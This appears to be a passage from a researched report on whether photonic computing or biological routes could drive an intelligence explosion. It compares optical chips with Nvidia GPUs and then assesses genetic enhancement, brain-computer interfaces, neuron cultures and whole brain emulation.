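Zhang's team tested this on random matrices from 10 × 10 to 50 × 50, and then on small networks that recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing. The optical device did some of the multiplications and a graphics processor (GPU), the usual kind of AI chip, did the other steps. Networks with negative weights ran only in simulation.

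The phrase "at the speed of light" is very misleading about the computer as a whole, because only the multiplication happens that fast. Light crosses the apparatus in a few nanoseconds, but the screens can change their patterns only 60 times a second. At the largest size in the random-matrix tests, this allows at most 7.5 million multiplications a second, whereas a leading AI chip does thousands of trillions.

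| | Taichi | Aalto method |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Recognising characters and photographs, generating music and pictures | Multiplying random matrices, recognising digits and clothing |
| Size | 64 inputs and 64 outputs per chip | Random matrices of up to 50 × 50 |
| Precision | The announcement gives accuracy on tasks but no number of bits | 8-bit modulators, with a normalised error below 0.1 |
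| Energy efficiency | 160 TOPS/W | 0.0026 TOPS/W |
| Energy for conversion and memory | The announcement calls the figure "on-chip" and has no separate figures for these | The main text doesn't break the figure down |

Zhang and colleagues built their prototype from off-the-shelf parts. They argue that specialised hardware would be far more efficient, and they are very likely right. Zhang expects major companies to add the method to their platforms within three to five years and calls this estimate conservative, but it looks optimistic given the prototype's current state.

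### Processors that run existing AI models

Two processors described in *Nature* in 2025 are much closer to practical computers. Lightmatter built one, which joins six chips in a single package with a million photonic parts and 50 billion transistors. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* reports that the processor ran existing image-recognition, language and game-playing models without modification, almost as accurately as a standard 32-bit computer. The models were small by current standards. The language model was a tiny version of BERT, which dates from 2018.

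Lightmatter's processor does 65.5 trillion operations a second using 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of light, or about 0.8 trillion operations per second per watt (TOPS/W). A table in the review *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (2025) lists the efficiency as 65.5 TOPS/W, which is about 80 times too high, though the review's text gives the correct numbers.

The other processor, by Hua and colleagues, multiplies 64 × 64 matrices. According to the review, it has an efficiency of 2.38 TOPS/W and a delay of three nanoseconds. The team used it on a hard optimisation problem that requires repeating the same kind of step many times, which makes a short delay especially useful.

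A photonic network that trains on the chip by backpropagation, the standard way to work out how to adjust each weight, may be the most important photonic result of 2026. *Cross-platform frequency-domain physical neural networks with identical models and parameters* (2026) cites the *Nature* paper from that year that describes it. Most photonic processors only run networks that electronic computers have already trained, so training on the chip is a necessary step towards using light to develop better AI.

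Other devices from 2026 were still small. Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues fitted a photonic processor with nine inputs and three outputs into a standard computer rack and connected it to PyTorch, an AI programming tool (*Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor*, 2026). *LightIN*, a programmable photonic chip, multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with a precision of about six bits. The chip in *On-chip 1 TOPS Hyperdimensional Photonic Tensor Core* (2026) reaches one trillion operations a second, and its designers project 491.5 trillion for a larger version.

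Such projections deserve some caution. *On the scaling limits of hypermultiplexed photonic tensor cores* (Morison, Al-Kayed and colleagues, November 2026) discusses an earlier design with a projected speed of about 262 trillion operations a second. That speed would require every path in the device to work at once, but the experimenters drove only one input modulator and one weight modulator at a time. At full speed, the measured precision was equivalent to just 1.7 bits.

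Morison and colleagues also modelled the best efficiency that this kind of chip could reach with today's components. They counted the lasers, amplifiers, detectors and converters. Their results make a useful comparison with the other devices:

| Device | Precision | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Aalto prototype | 8-bit modulators | 0.0026 TOPS/W |
| Lightmatter processor | 16-bit format | 0.8 TOPS/W |
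| LightIN | about 6 bits | 1.1 TOPS/W |
| Best modelled photonic chip | 2 bits | 3.9 TOPS/W |
| Best modelled photonic chip | 4 bits | 1.4 TOPS/W |
| Best modelled photonic chip | 8 bits | 0.025 TOPS/W |
| Nvidia H100 | 8 bits | 2.8 TOPS/W |
| Nvidia B200 | 8 bits | 4.5 TOPS/W |
| Nvidia B300 | 4 bits | 12.3 TOPS/W |

The comparison is rough because the number formats differ. It also favours the modelled photonic chips, because the model leaves out memory and cooling, while Nvidia's figures use the power rating of the whole chip package. The best Nvidia chip is still almost nine times as efficient as the best modelled photonic chip at four bits, and about 180 times as efficient at eight bits. Morison and colleagues studied only one family of designs, and they reject "both triumphal and defeatist readings" of their results. But Taichi's 160 TOPS/W looks much less impressive when compared with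 a model that counts the supporting parts.

### What holds photonic chips back

A digital chip only has to distinguish ones from zeros, whereas a photonic chip has to distinguish many slightly different levels of brightness. Each extra bit of precision doubles the number of levels. Light arrives as individual photons at random times, which makes any measurement of brightness a little uncertain. Tait calculates that when this randomness is the main source of noise, each extra bit takes eight times as much light, so going from two bits to eight takes about 260,000 times as much. He concludes that photonic chips probably can't match the energy efficiency of electronic ones at eight bits or more, although they could still respond faster.

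AI models increasingly use four-bit numbers, which helps photonic chips but also helps electronic chips such as the B300. Lightmatter partly worked around its processor's limited numerical range by giving each block of numbers a shared scale factor and amplifying weak signals before converting them to digital form. This let the processor run models that would normally need a wider range.

Light also gets weaker at every stage. Some of it leaks out or strays into neighbouring channels. In simulations for *Analysis of Loss and Crosstalk Noise* (2023), these two effects reduced the accuracy of photonic networks by up to 84%. If one input has to reach 500 outputs, each output gets at most a five-hundredth of the light. Tait shows that because the lasers have to supply enough light for every output, the energy per multiplication in very large photonic chips falls towards a fixed minimum, not almost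 to zero as some researchers had predicted.

Amplifiers can restore the light, but they use power and add noise. In Morison and colleagues' model, the amplifiers limit all of the best designs. Converting between light and electricity also uses a lot of power. For two to four bits, the receivers and converters use 39–56% of the power in the most efficient designs.

Another difficulty is that a neural network needs nonlinear functions between its layers as well as multiplication. One such function changes every negative number to zero. Without these functions, a stack of layers can do no more than a single layer. Beams of light normally pass through each other without interacting, so photonic computers usually convert the signal back to electricity to apply them. Penn Engineering has announced a chip that applies them with light, which could remove some of the conversions if it works at a larger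 scale.

Photonic parts are also much larger than transistors. Tait allows 20 micrometres for each silicon ring, so one square centimetre has room for 250,000 rings, enough to connect 500 optical neurons to one another. He estimated in 2021 that such a chip would use about a kilowatt, roughly as much as an electric heater.

The estimate is approximate and assumes ordinary silicon rings that use heat to stay tuned to the right colours, with signals changing ten billion times a second. By Tait's own figure of 14 milliwatts per ring, the tuning alone would take 3.5 kilowatts. But the chip would also do 2.5 quadrillion multiplications a second, so at one kilowatt it would be about as efficient as a B200. The kilowatt figure reflects 2021 technology rather than a physical limit, since Tait thought the power could fall to about one watt "in the foreseeable future" if engineers combined several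 technologies that had already worked separately in laboratories.

Each photonic chip holds so few weights that running a large model means reloading them repeatedly. Lightmatter's processor has four 128 × 128 units, which hold about 65,000 weights at a time. Using every weight in a trillion-weight language model once would require refilling the units about 15 million times. Each refill involves fetching weights from electronic memory and converting them, so the advantage of leaving the weights in place largely disappears.

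### A faster multiplier in the same computer

Suppose an AI program takes 100 hours and spends 80 of them multiplying matrices. If a photonic chip multiplies them 100 times as fast, those 80 hours become 48 minutes. The other 20 hours don't change, so the program takes 20.8 hours and runs 4.8 times as fast. Even if multiplication took no time, the program would still take 20 hours, so it could never run more than five times as fast.

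This is Amdahl's law, the rule behind Thorstad's warning about bottlenecks. If multiplication takes up a share *p* of the running time and becomes *s* times as fast, then:

**overall speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)**

The 80% is only an assumption, and the real share depends on the model, the chip and the task. The result is very sensitive to it:

| Share of time spent multiplying | Speedup if light is 100 times as fast | Maximum speedup |
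|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 17 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 50 times | 100 times |

Lightmatter says that moving data and reading memory now take at least as much time and energy as computation. If so, the first row is probably more accurate than the second. The gain could be smaller still, because chips often fetch data while multiplying. If fetching already takes as long as multiplying, a faster multiplier saves no time.

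A 4.8-fold speedup would still be valuable. If companies used all of it to train larger models, and photonic chips were as cheap and plentiful as today's chips, it would add about ten points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about eight months of progress at the recent pace.

### Where light is already useful

Light is much better suited to carrying data than to doing arithmetic. An optical link only has to distinguish ones from zeros, so noise matters far less than it does in arithmetic, and the link doesn't need nonlinear functions. Data centers already use optical fibers to connect computers, and companies are now moving the optical parts closer to the chips.

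Lightmatter introduced its photonic processor with a note saying that today's problem is connecting millions of chips and that the company is fully committed to solving it. Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next* reports that the company showed four racks of production hardware for optical links in 2025. It says one link carries eight times as much data as existing products in the same space. The company is advertising its own product, but its decision to prioritize links is informative because it has also built one of the most advanced photonic processors.

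Better links speed up the part of the program that a faster multiplier doesn't affect. In the 100-hour example, suppose optical links cut the other 20 hours to ten. With electronic multiplication, the program takes 90 hours, a small improvement. With photonic multiplication, it takes 10.8 hours and so runs more than nine times as fast as the original. Together, the two uses of light therefore give a much larger speedup than either gives alone.

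Lower energy use would also help because companies have trouble getting enough electricity for new data centers. If half of a data center's power goes to multiplication and photonic chips do it with a tenth of the energy, the same power supply can support about 1.8 times as much computing. Companies could then run more AI researchers and experiments without waiting for new power stations. Like the speedup, this gain is limited, because the same supply would support only twice as much computing even if multiplication used no energy.

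### What would raise the chance of an explosion

The least demanding test for a photonic computer is whether it can train and run a leading language model for less money than the electronic computers on sale at the time. The comparison would have to include the cost of converters, memory, cooling and the electronic chips that do the remaining work. No photonic computer is close to passing this test, and Nvidia's chips keep improving. Passing it would bring a one-time reduction in costs.

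Photonic chips would make an intelligence explosion more likely only if AI kept designing better ones, factories made each version in large numbers, and each version supported enough extra research to make the next improvement larger or faster.

Photonics could plausibly support a stronger hardware loop than ordinary electronics. Davidson and colleagues lowered their estimate of the returns to chip research because today's chips are approaching physical limits. Photonic chips may have more room to improve at low precision. Tait's path from a kilowatt to a watt is a thousandfold gain, which would take about 17 years at the rate AI chips' performance per dollar has been improving. If AI could find most of those improvements in a few years, the hardware loop would be much stronger than it is now.

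The record since 2021 gives little support for such rapid progress. Five years after Tait's estimate, Morison and colleagues' best four-bit design is still less efficient than an H100. They find that the largest gains would come from better amplifiers and from reducing the light lost where parts join. AI can simulate such parts quickly, but engineers still have to make them, measure them and find out why they don't match the simulation. Photonics is therefore slow to improve, at least until AI can also speed up laboratory work and manufacturing.

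Photonics might shorten a training run beyond the point where adding more chips stops helping. A chip with a very short delay could finish each step sooner and so reduce the generation time of the whole loop. The three-nanosecond processor suggests that light can provide short delays, but it multiplies only small matrices. In a large training run, memory, conversion and communication between chips would probably take much longer than the multiplication itself.

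The strongest evidence of a change would be a photonic system that completed a full-size training run faster and with less total energy than the best electronic system, followed within months by a clearly better version designed largely by AI. A laboratory record for operations per watt would be much weaker evidence, even if it were a thousandfold improvement.

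## Enhanced brains and brain-computer hybrids as a route to an explosion

An intelligence explosion could in principle start with better brains instead of better chips, and Vinge's routes to superhuman intelligence included improving people. The philosopher David Pearce developed this idea most fully in *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), which describes people as "recursively self-improving organic robots" who will learn to edit their own source code, meaning their DNA.

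In Pearce's account, adults edit their own genes, using "narrow" AI, which is good at one kind of task, to simulate the effects of a change before making it. If a change makes someone better at genetics, they can find the next one more easily. Pearce expects people to start with single genes, move on to hundreds at a time, and use stem cells to grow extra brain tissue. He emphasises adults because improving people only through their children would take "hundreds and perhaps thousands of years", which he doesn't count as an explosion.

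Another version of the idea uses brain organoids, small clumps of brain cells that researchers grow from stem cells. Some people think joining organoids to computers is the fastest way to build AI as capable as a person, because living tissue and software have different strengths. A reader commenting on the online essay *Biological superintelligence* adds that such a hybrid would also benefit from advances in ordinary AI.

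### Four rounds a century or 400

If a human generation takes 25 years, a century allows four rounds of genetic improvement, compared with 400 rounds of AI improvement if a company can train a better model every three months. Suppose each model is only 1% better at research than the last. After 25 years, the newest model would be about 2.7 times as good as the original, so each human generation would have to be 2.7 times as good at research as its parents to keep up.

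Other biological routes have shorter rounds, but speed helps only if each gain makes the next one easier:

| Route | What improves | Time for one round | Does the gain help the next round? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic selection and editing | People's genes | About 25 years for children, unknown for adults | Yes, if the enhanced people work on genetics |
| Brain-computer interfaces | The connection between a person and a computer | Probably years, because new implants need surgery and safety trials | Perhaps a little, but the brain stays the same |
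| Neural tissue on chips | How cultured cells respond to signals | Months to grow new tissue | Nobody has shown that it does |
| Brain emulation | The speed and number of copies of a mind, and later its design | A long wait for the first copy, then possibly days | Yes, if the copies can learn and do research |

### Genetic selection and editing

Bostrom thought that genetic technology might produce a population whose average member was more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived. *SRG 4*, a reading guide to his book *Superintelligence*, highlights a method called iterated embryo selection, which fits many rounds of selection into one human generation. Researchers would choose the embryos with the most promising genes, turn cells from them into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and choose again.

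This might produce a large gain, but the same scientists would make the choices in every round until the first enhanced children grew up and could join the research. Each cycle of the loop needed for an explosion, in which enhanced people develop better enhancements, would therefore still take about 25 years, however many rounds of selection took place in the laboratory.

Editing adults would avoid this delay, but it is probably harder and more limited, because an adult's brain has already developed. Edits could also have side effects. Pearce gives the example of mice with extra copies of a gene for a receptor called NR2B. The mice learned better but also seemed more sensitive to pain. He imagines a person making the same change and then altering a different gene, SCN9A, to reduce the pain. Each extra change could have its own side effects, and Pearce acknowledges that the complications "soon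 snowball", though he expects software to help.

Pearce also says that long-term trials of such changes would take decades and would be hard to control, because everyone except identical twins is genetically unique. He therefore expects "biohackers" to experiment on themselves without official approval. This would save time, but an experiment on one person is a poor test of whether a change raises intelligence. Biohackers also could not repeat the same test thousands of times, as self-improving programs can.

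### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface could give someone direct access to a computer's memory and speed. Neuralink and several other companies are developing such devices, but in 2026 implants are still mainly medical. *Organoid Brain‐Machine‐Interface Devices for Central Nervous System Repair*, a 2026 review, discusses devices that could detect when a patient tries to move, then stimulate the brain or tissue grafted into it to strengthen the right signals. These devices are meant to restore lost abilities, which is a long way from making a healthy scientist more intelligent.

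Brain-computer connections also record only a tiny fraction of the brain's neurons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) finds that electrodes can now record several thousand neurons at once, up from a few hundred in 2008. A human brain has about 86 billion, so even a device that recorded 8,600 would capture only one in every ten million.

A faster connection between brain and computer might not help much, because healthy people can already exchange information with computers through their eyes and hands. Suppose an AI system writes a 100,000-word research report. Someone who reads 250 words a minute would need almost seven hours to read it. An implant that doubled their reading speed would save more than three hours, but they would still have to understand the report and decide what to do about it.

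*Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (Kitamura, 2025) presents a theoretical model in which a computer connected to a brain through an interface can grow indefinitely, but the brain can take in only so much of its output. Beyond some point, the person can't properly judge the computer's recommendations, so it is doubtful whether their decisions are really their own. Kitamura calls this a limit on authentic consent.

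An organoid joined to the brain would raise the limit by adding to the brain itself, but a large one might change the person's sense of who they are. The model compares the options like this:

| | Processing capacity | Risk to identity | Capacity for authentic consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain alone | Limited | None | Limited |
| Brain and interface | No limit | None | Limited |
| Brain and organoid | No limit | Uncontrolled | No limit |
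| Brain, interface and organoid | No limit | Controlled | No limit |

Kitamura favours combining an organoid with a computer, because the computer can supply some of the extra capacity and the organoid can then be smaller. But these results follow from assumptions, not measurements, and "no limit" holds only if engineering is sufficiently advanced. The combination's advantage may also be temporary. In the model, capacity for consent grows only if the organoid does, so keeping up with rapidly improving AI would require an ever larger organoid, which would raise the risk to identity again.

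The limit on consent probably applies to research too. If a scientist can't follow the attached computer's work, the computer is doing the research, and any resulting explosion would be an ordinary AI explosion. Kitamura also leaves out how quickly each technology could improve, which matters more for an explosion than its final capacity.

### Neurons that play Pong

The best-known evidence for computing with living tissue comes from Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*. They grew neurons from mouse embryos or human stem cells on a chip covered with electrodes, then connected the chip to a simplified version of Pong, a video game in which the player moves a paddle to hit a ball. It worked like this:

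1. Eight electrodes stimulated the cells to indicate where the ball was. The choice of electrode and the rate of the pulses gave its position.
2. The chip measured activity in other areas of the culture. More activity in one area moved the paddle up, and more in another moved it down.
3. When the paddle hit the ball, the cells received a brief, regular signal. When it missed, they received four seconds of random stimulation.

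The experiment relied on a theory that networks of neurons change their activity to avoid unpredictable signals. Across 399 sessions, Kagan and colleagues compared the first five minutes of play with the following fifteen. The mouse and human cultures both got better at keeping the ball in play. Three kinds of control didn't improve: chips without cells, a simulated player that moved at random, and cultures that received no information about the ball. The human cells started out worse than these controls but ended slightly better than the mouse cells.

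In a second experiment with 486 sessions, the cultures improved only when hits and misses led to different signals, which is good evidence that the cells were responding to feedback. But Kagan and colleagues found no significant improvement from one day to the next over three days. An intelligence explosion would require gains that accumulate, and these cultures seem to have made most of theirs within a session.

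*Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025) compared the cultures with three deep-learning algorithms. Each algorithm got 70 rallies of practice, about as many as a culture played in a 20-minute session, and the cultures played better. Living neurons may therefore learn more from a small amount of experience, which would be useful in science, where experiments are often slow and expensive. But software can usually practise on thousands of simulated games very quickly, and the 70-rally limit removed this advantage.

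Other groups have tried different tasks:

- Mouse organoids learned to control a simulated balancing task with help from a reinforcement-learning algorithm, according to the 2025 review *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*. In another experiment it describes, researchers linked two human organoids, which developed more complex activity than single ones.
- A system called Brainoware used human organoids to help recognise speech and predict the behaviour of an equation. As *Engineering brain organoids for functional validation and translational applications* explains, ordinary software interprets the tissue's responses.
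- Another experiment used organoids to help recognise Braille characters. The researchers say in *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids* that it doesn't directly test whether organoids can learn.

Cortical Labs, the Australian company behind the Pong experiment, attracted much more attention in February 2026 with a video of 200,000 human neurons playing the shooting game Doom. The neurons played badly, and their character died often. Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* reports that a standard learning algorithm did better with the neurons than without them, which suggests that the cells contributed something.

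It is unclear how much the neurons contributed to playing Doom. Sean Cole, the independent researcher who built the system, warned that the software that translates the neurons' signals tends to learn to play the game by itself. *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence* (Buntz, 2026) concludes that nobody has shown that the neurons can choose the moves. Cole included settings that let other people test this.

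New neurons take roughly one to three months to mature, about as long as a short training run for a large AI model. A bigger obstacle than this delay is that nobody can copy what a culture has learned the way companies copy AI models. Every new culture has to start from the beginning, and Cortical Labs's machines keep their cells alive for six months at most. Retraining might not matter for a skill that takes five minutes to learn, but it would matter a lot for scientific expertise.

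Living tissue could still be useful because it needs so little energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Cortical Labs has opened a small neuron-based data center in Melbourne and is building another in Singapore, but Bloomberg's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026) says any challenge to mainstream technology is "years or decades away".

### Why emulation is different

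A whole brain emulation is a computer model that behaves like a particular brain because it reproduces that brain's internal processes. To make one, researchers would have to preserve a brain, slice it, map its neurons and connections, and work out how each type of neuron behaves.

A brain emulation would be software, so it would avoid the two main problems with biological enhancement. A company could copy an emulated scientist as soon as it had enough computers, instead of waiting 25 years for another expert. The copies could also run faster than a biological brain.

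Copying emulated people could produce a large workforce able to study its own design, although, as Chalmers pointed out, copying doesn't make anyone more intelligent. An emulated scientist could add neurons to a copy, test it for a few days, and return to the earlier version if the change did harm. Each successful change might make the next one easier to find. In the 1998 collection *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, Bostrom suggested that the first superintelligences might be emulated people running at high speed if ordinary AI software proved too difficult to write.

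Researchers are still far from emulating a person. The costs below are simple multiplications, using neuron counts from the *Research Report* (2025) of the State of Brain Emulation project:

| Brain | Neurons | Wiring map | Cost at $100 a neuron | Cost at $1 a neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | Complete | $30,000 | $300 |
| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete | $14 million | $140,000 |
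| Mouse | 70 million | None yet | $7 billion | $70 million |
| Human | 86 billion | None yet | $8.6 trillion | $86 billion |

Mapping the roundworm cost about $16,500 per neuron, while recent work on zebrafish larvae cost roughly $100 per neuron. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects that the cost will fall towards $1 by 2030. Mammals' neurons are larger and harder to trace, so the low figures may be too optimistic for mice and people. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 estimate that a mouse map would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for people to check the results. AI could do this checking, which makes up more than 95% of the total, much more cheaply.

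A map isn't enough to emulate a brain, however. Researchers have had the roundworm's wiring diagram for almost four decades and still can't emulate the worm faithfully. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has recorded every signal from at least 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, so modellers have little data to test their simulations against. Fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

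Memory may be the hardest part of emulating a brain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo whose author used Claude for many of the estimates, points out that most brain simulations keep the strength of every connection fixed. An emulated scientist with fixed connections might behave normally for a few minutes but couldn't learn anything new. To model learning, researchers would have to find out how connections change over hours and days, but the methods that show connections clearly enough destroy the tissue.

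Simulations are nevertheless getting larger. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* (2025) describes a model of the mouse cortex that runs on a supercomputer. In 2024 another group simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, but the simulation ran about 120 times slower than a brain.

Even a working emulation would be expensive to run. The memo estimates that emulating one person would take 10,000–40,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and that the emulation could run at up to about five times human speed. Running it on 20,000 chips would cost about $40,000 an hour. All the AI chips projected in the memo for the end of 2027 could run about 5,000 emulations, which at top speed would do as much thinking as 25,000 people. By comparison, Chan and colleagues' estimate for AI researchers on OpenAI's machines alone was about 20 million.

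These figures are rough, and a simpler model of the brain might need far less computing power. But emulation would have to become hundreds of times cheaper before it could compete with AI as a source of researchers.

### Do the easy improvements run out?

Hanson objected more generally in the 1998 collection that people improve the easiest things first, so each further gain may take more effort "as the easy wins are exhausted". Students get better at learning as they learn, but schools teach the most valuable ideas first, and the benefits of further schooling eventually shrink. Average IQ scores rose a lot during the 20th century, but at a steady rate. Computers also made engineers much more capable without speeding up Moore's law.

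Hanson's examples mostly involve better education or tools, which Yudkowsky would call weak self-improvement. We can't infer from them what would happen if people could redesign the brain. Pearce thinks evolution couldn't reach some improvements, either because the steps in between would have been harmful or because a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. If he is right, the first improvements could be large.

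That still doesn't show that they would keep coming. Hanson himself expected that emulated people might find some easy improvements, which would cause bursts of economic growth. If his objection is right, a large jump in human ability is still possible, but a long series of them is less likely. The objection applies most strongly to genetic enhancement, where even a small slowdown could add decades.

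### Would enhanced people be safer than machines?

*Biological superintelligence* argues that enhanced or emulated people would already have human values, which avoids the problem of giving those values to a machine. This is a real advantage, because a person who becomes more intelligent starts with human feelings and relationships, while an AI system's aims depend on how well its training worked.

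But human values don't guarantee good behaviour. Pearce, who strongly supports enhancement, points out that humans killed more than 100 million of each other in the 20th century, and thinks leaving human nature as it is would be more dangerous. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that an emulated person would in a sense be "aligned or mostly-aligned", but warns that they would also be very powerful and cut off from the rest of humanity.

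Enhancing a brain could also change the values that were supposed to make this route safe. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* notes that common drugs and small genetic differences can alter personality, memory and emotion. An emulation with slight errors might be "effectively drunk or insane", and making it much more intelligent would be a far bigger change than any of these. Gradually enhancing living people looks safer, partly because others would have years to notice problems, but it is also the slowest route.

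### Can AI speed up the biological routes?

When critics object that biological enhancement is too slow, the usual reply is that AI will do the research. AI could choose genes to edit, check maps of the brain and design better implants. *Biological superintelligence* suggests using AI that is still less capable than people to create enhanced humans before more dangerous AI arrives. One reader commented on the essay that most people in the field expect neither emulation nor good brain extensions to come first.

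AI can't speed up every step equally. Enhanced children would still take about two decades to grow up, however quickly AI chose their genes. AI would speed up brain emulation much more, but the memo estimates that emulation would still take at least six months after human-level AI arrives, and more realistically over a year. Preparing a human brain for scanning takes several weeks, neurons for experiments need months to mature, and researchers would want to emulate a mouse before destroying a person's brain.

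AI companies could train several new generations of models in that year. The AI that made emulation possible would probably be doing much of the work on its own successors by then, so emulation is more likely to follow an AI explosion than to start one.

A long pause in AI development would change this. If governments stopped companies from building more capable AI but allowed brain research to continue, emulated or enhanced people could become the most capable researchers available. The memo gives about a 1% chance that the world would agree to such a pause and that emulations would also be useful for safety.
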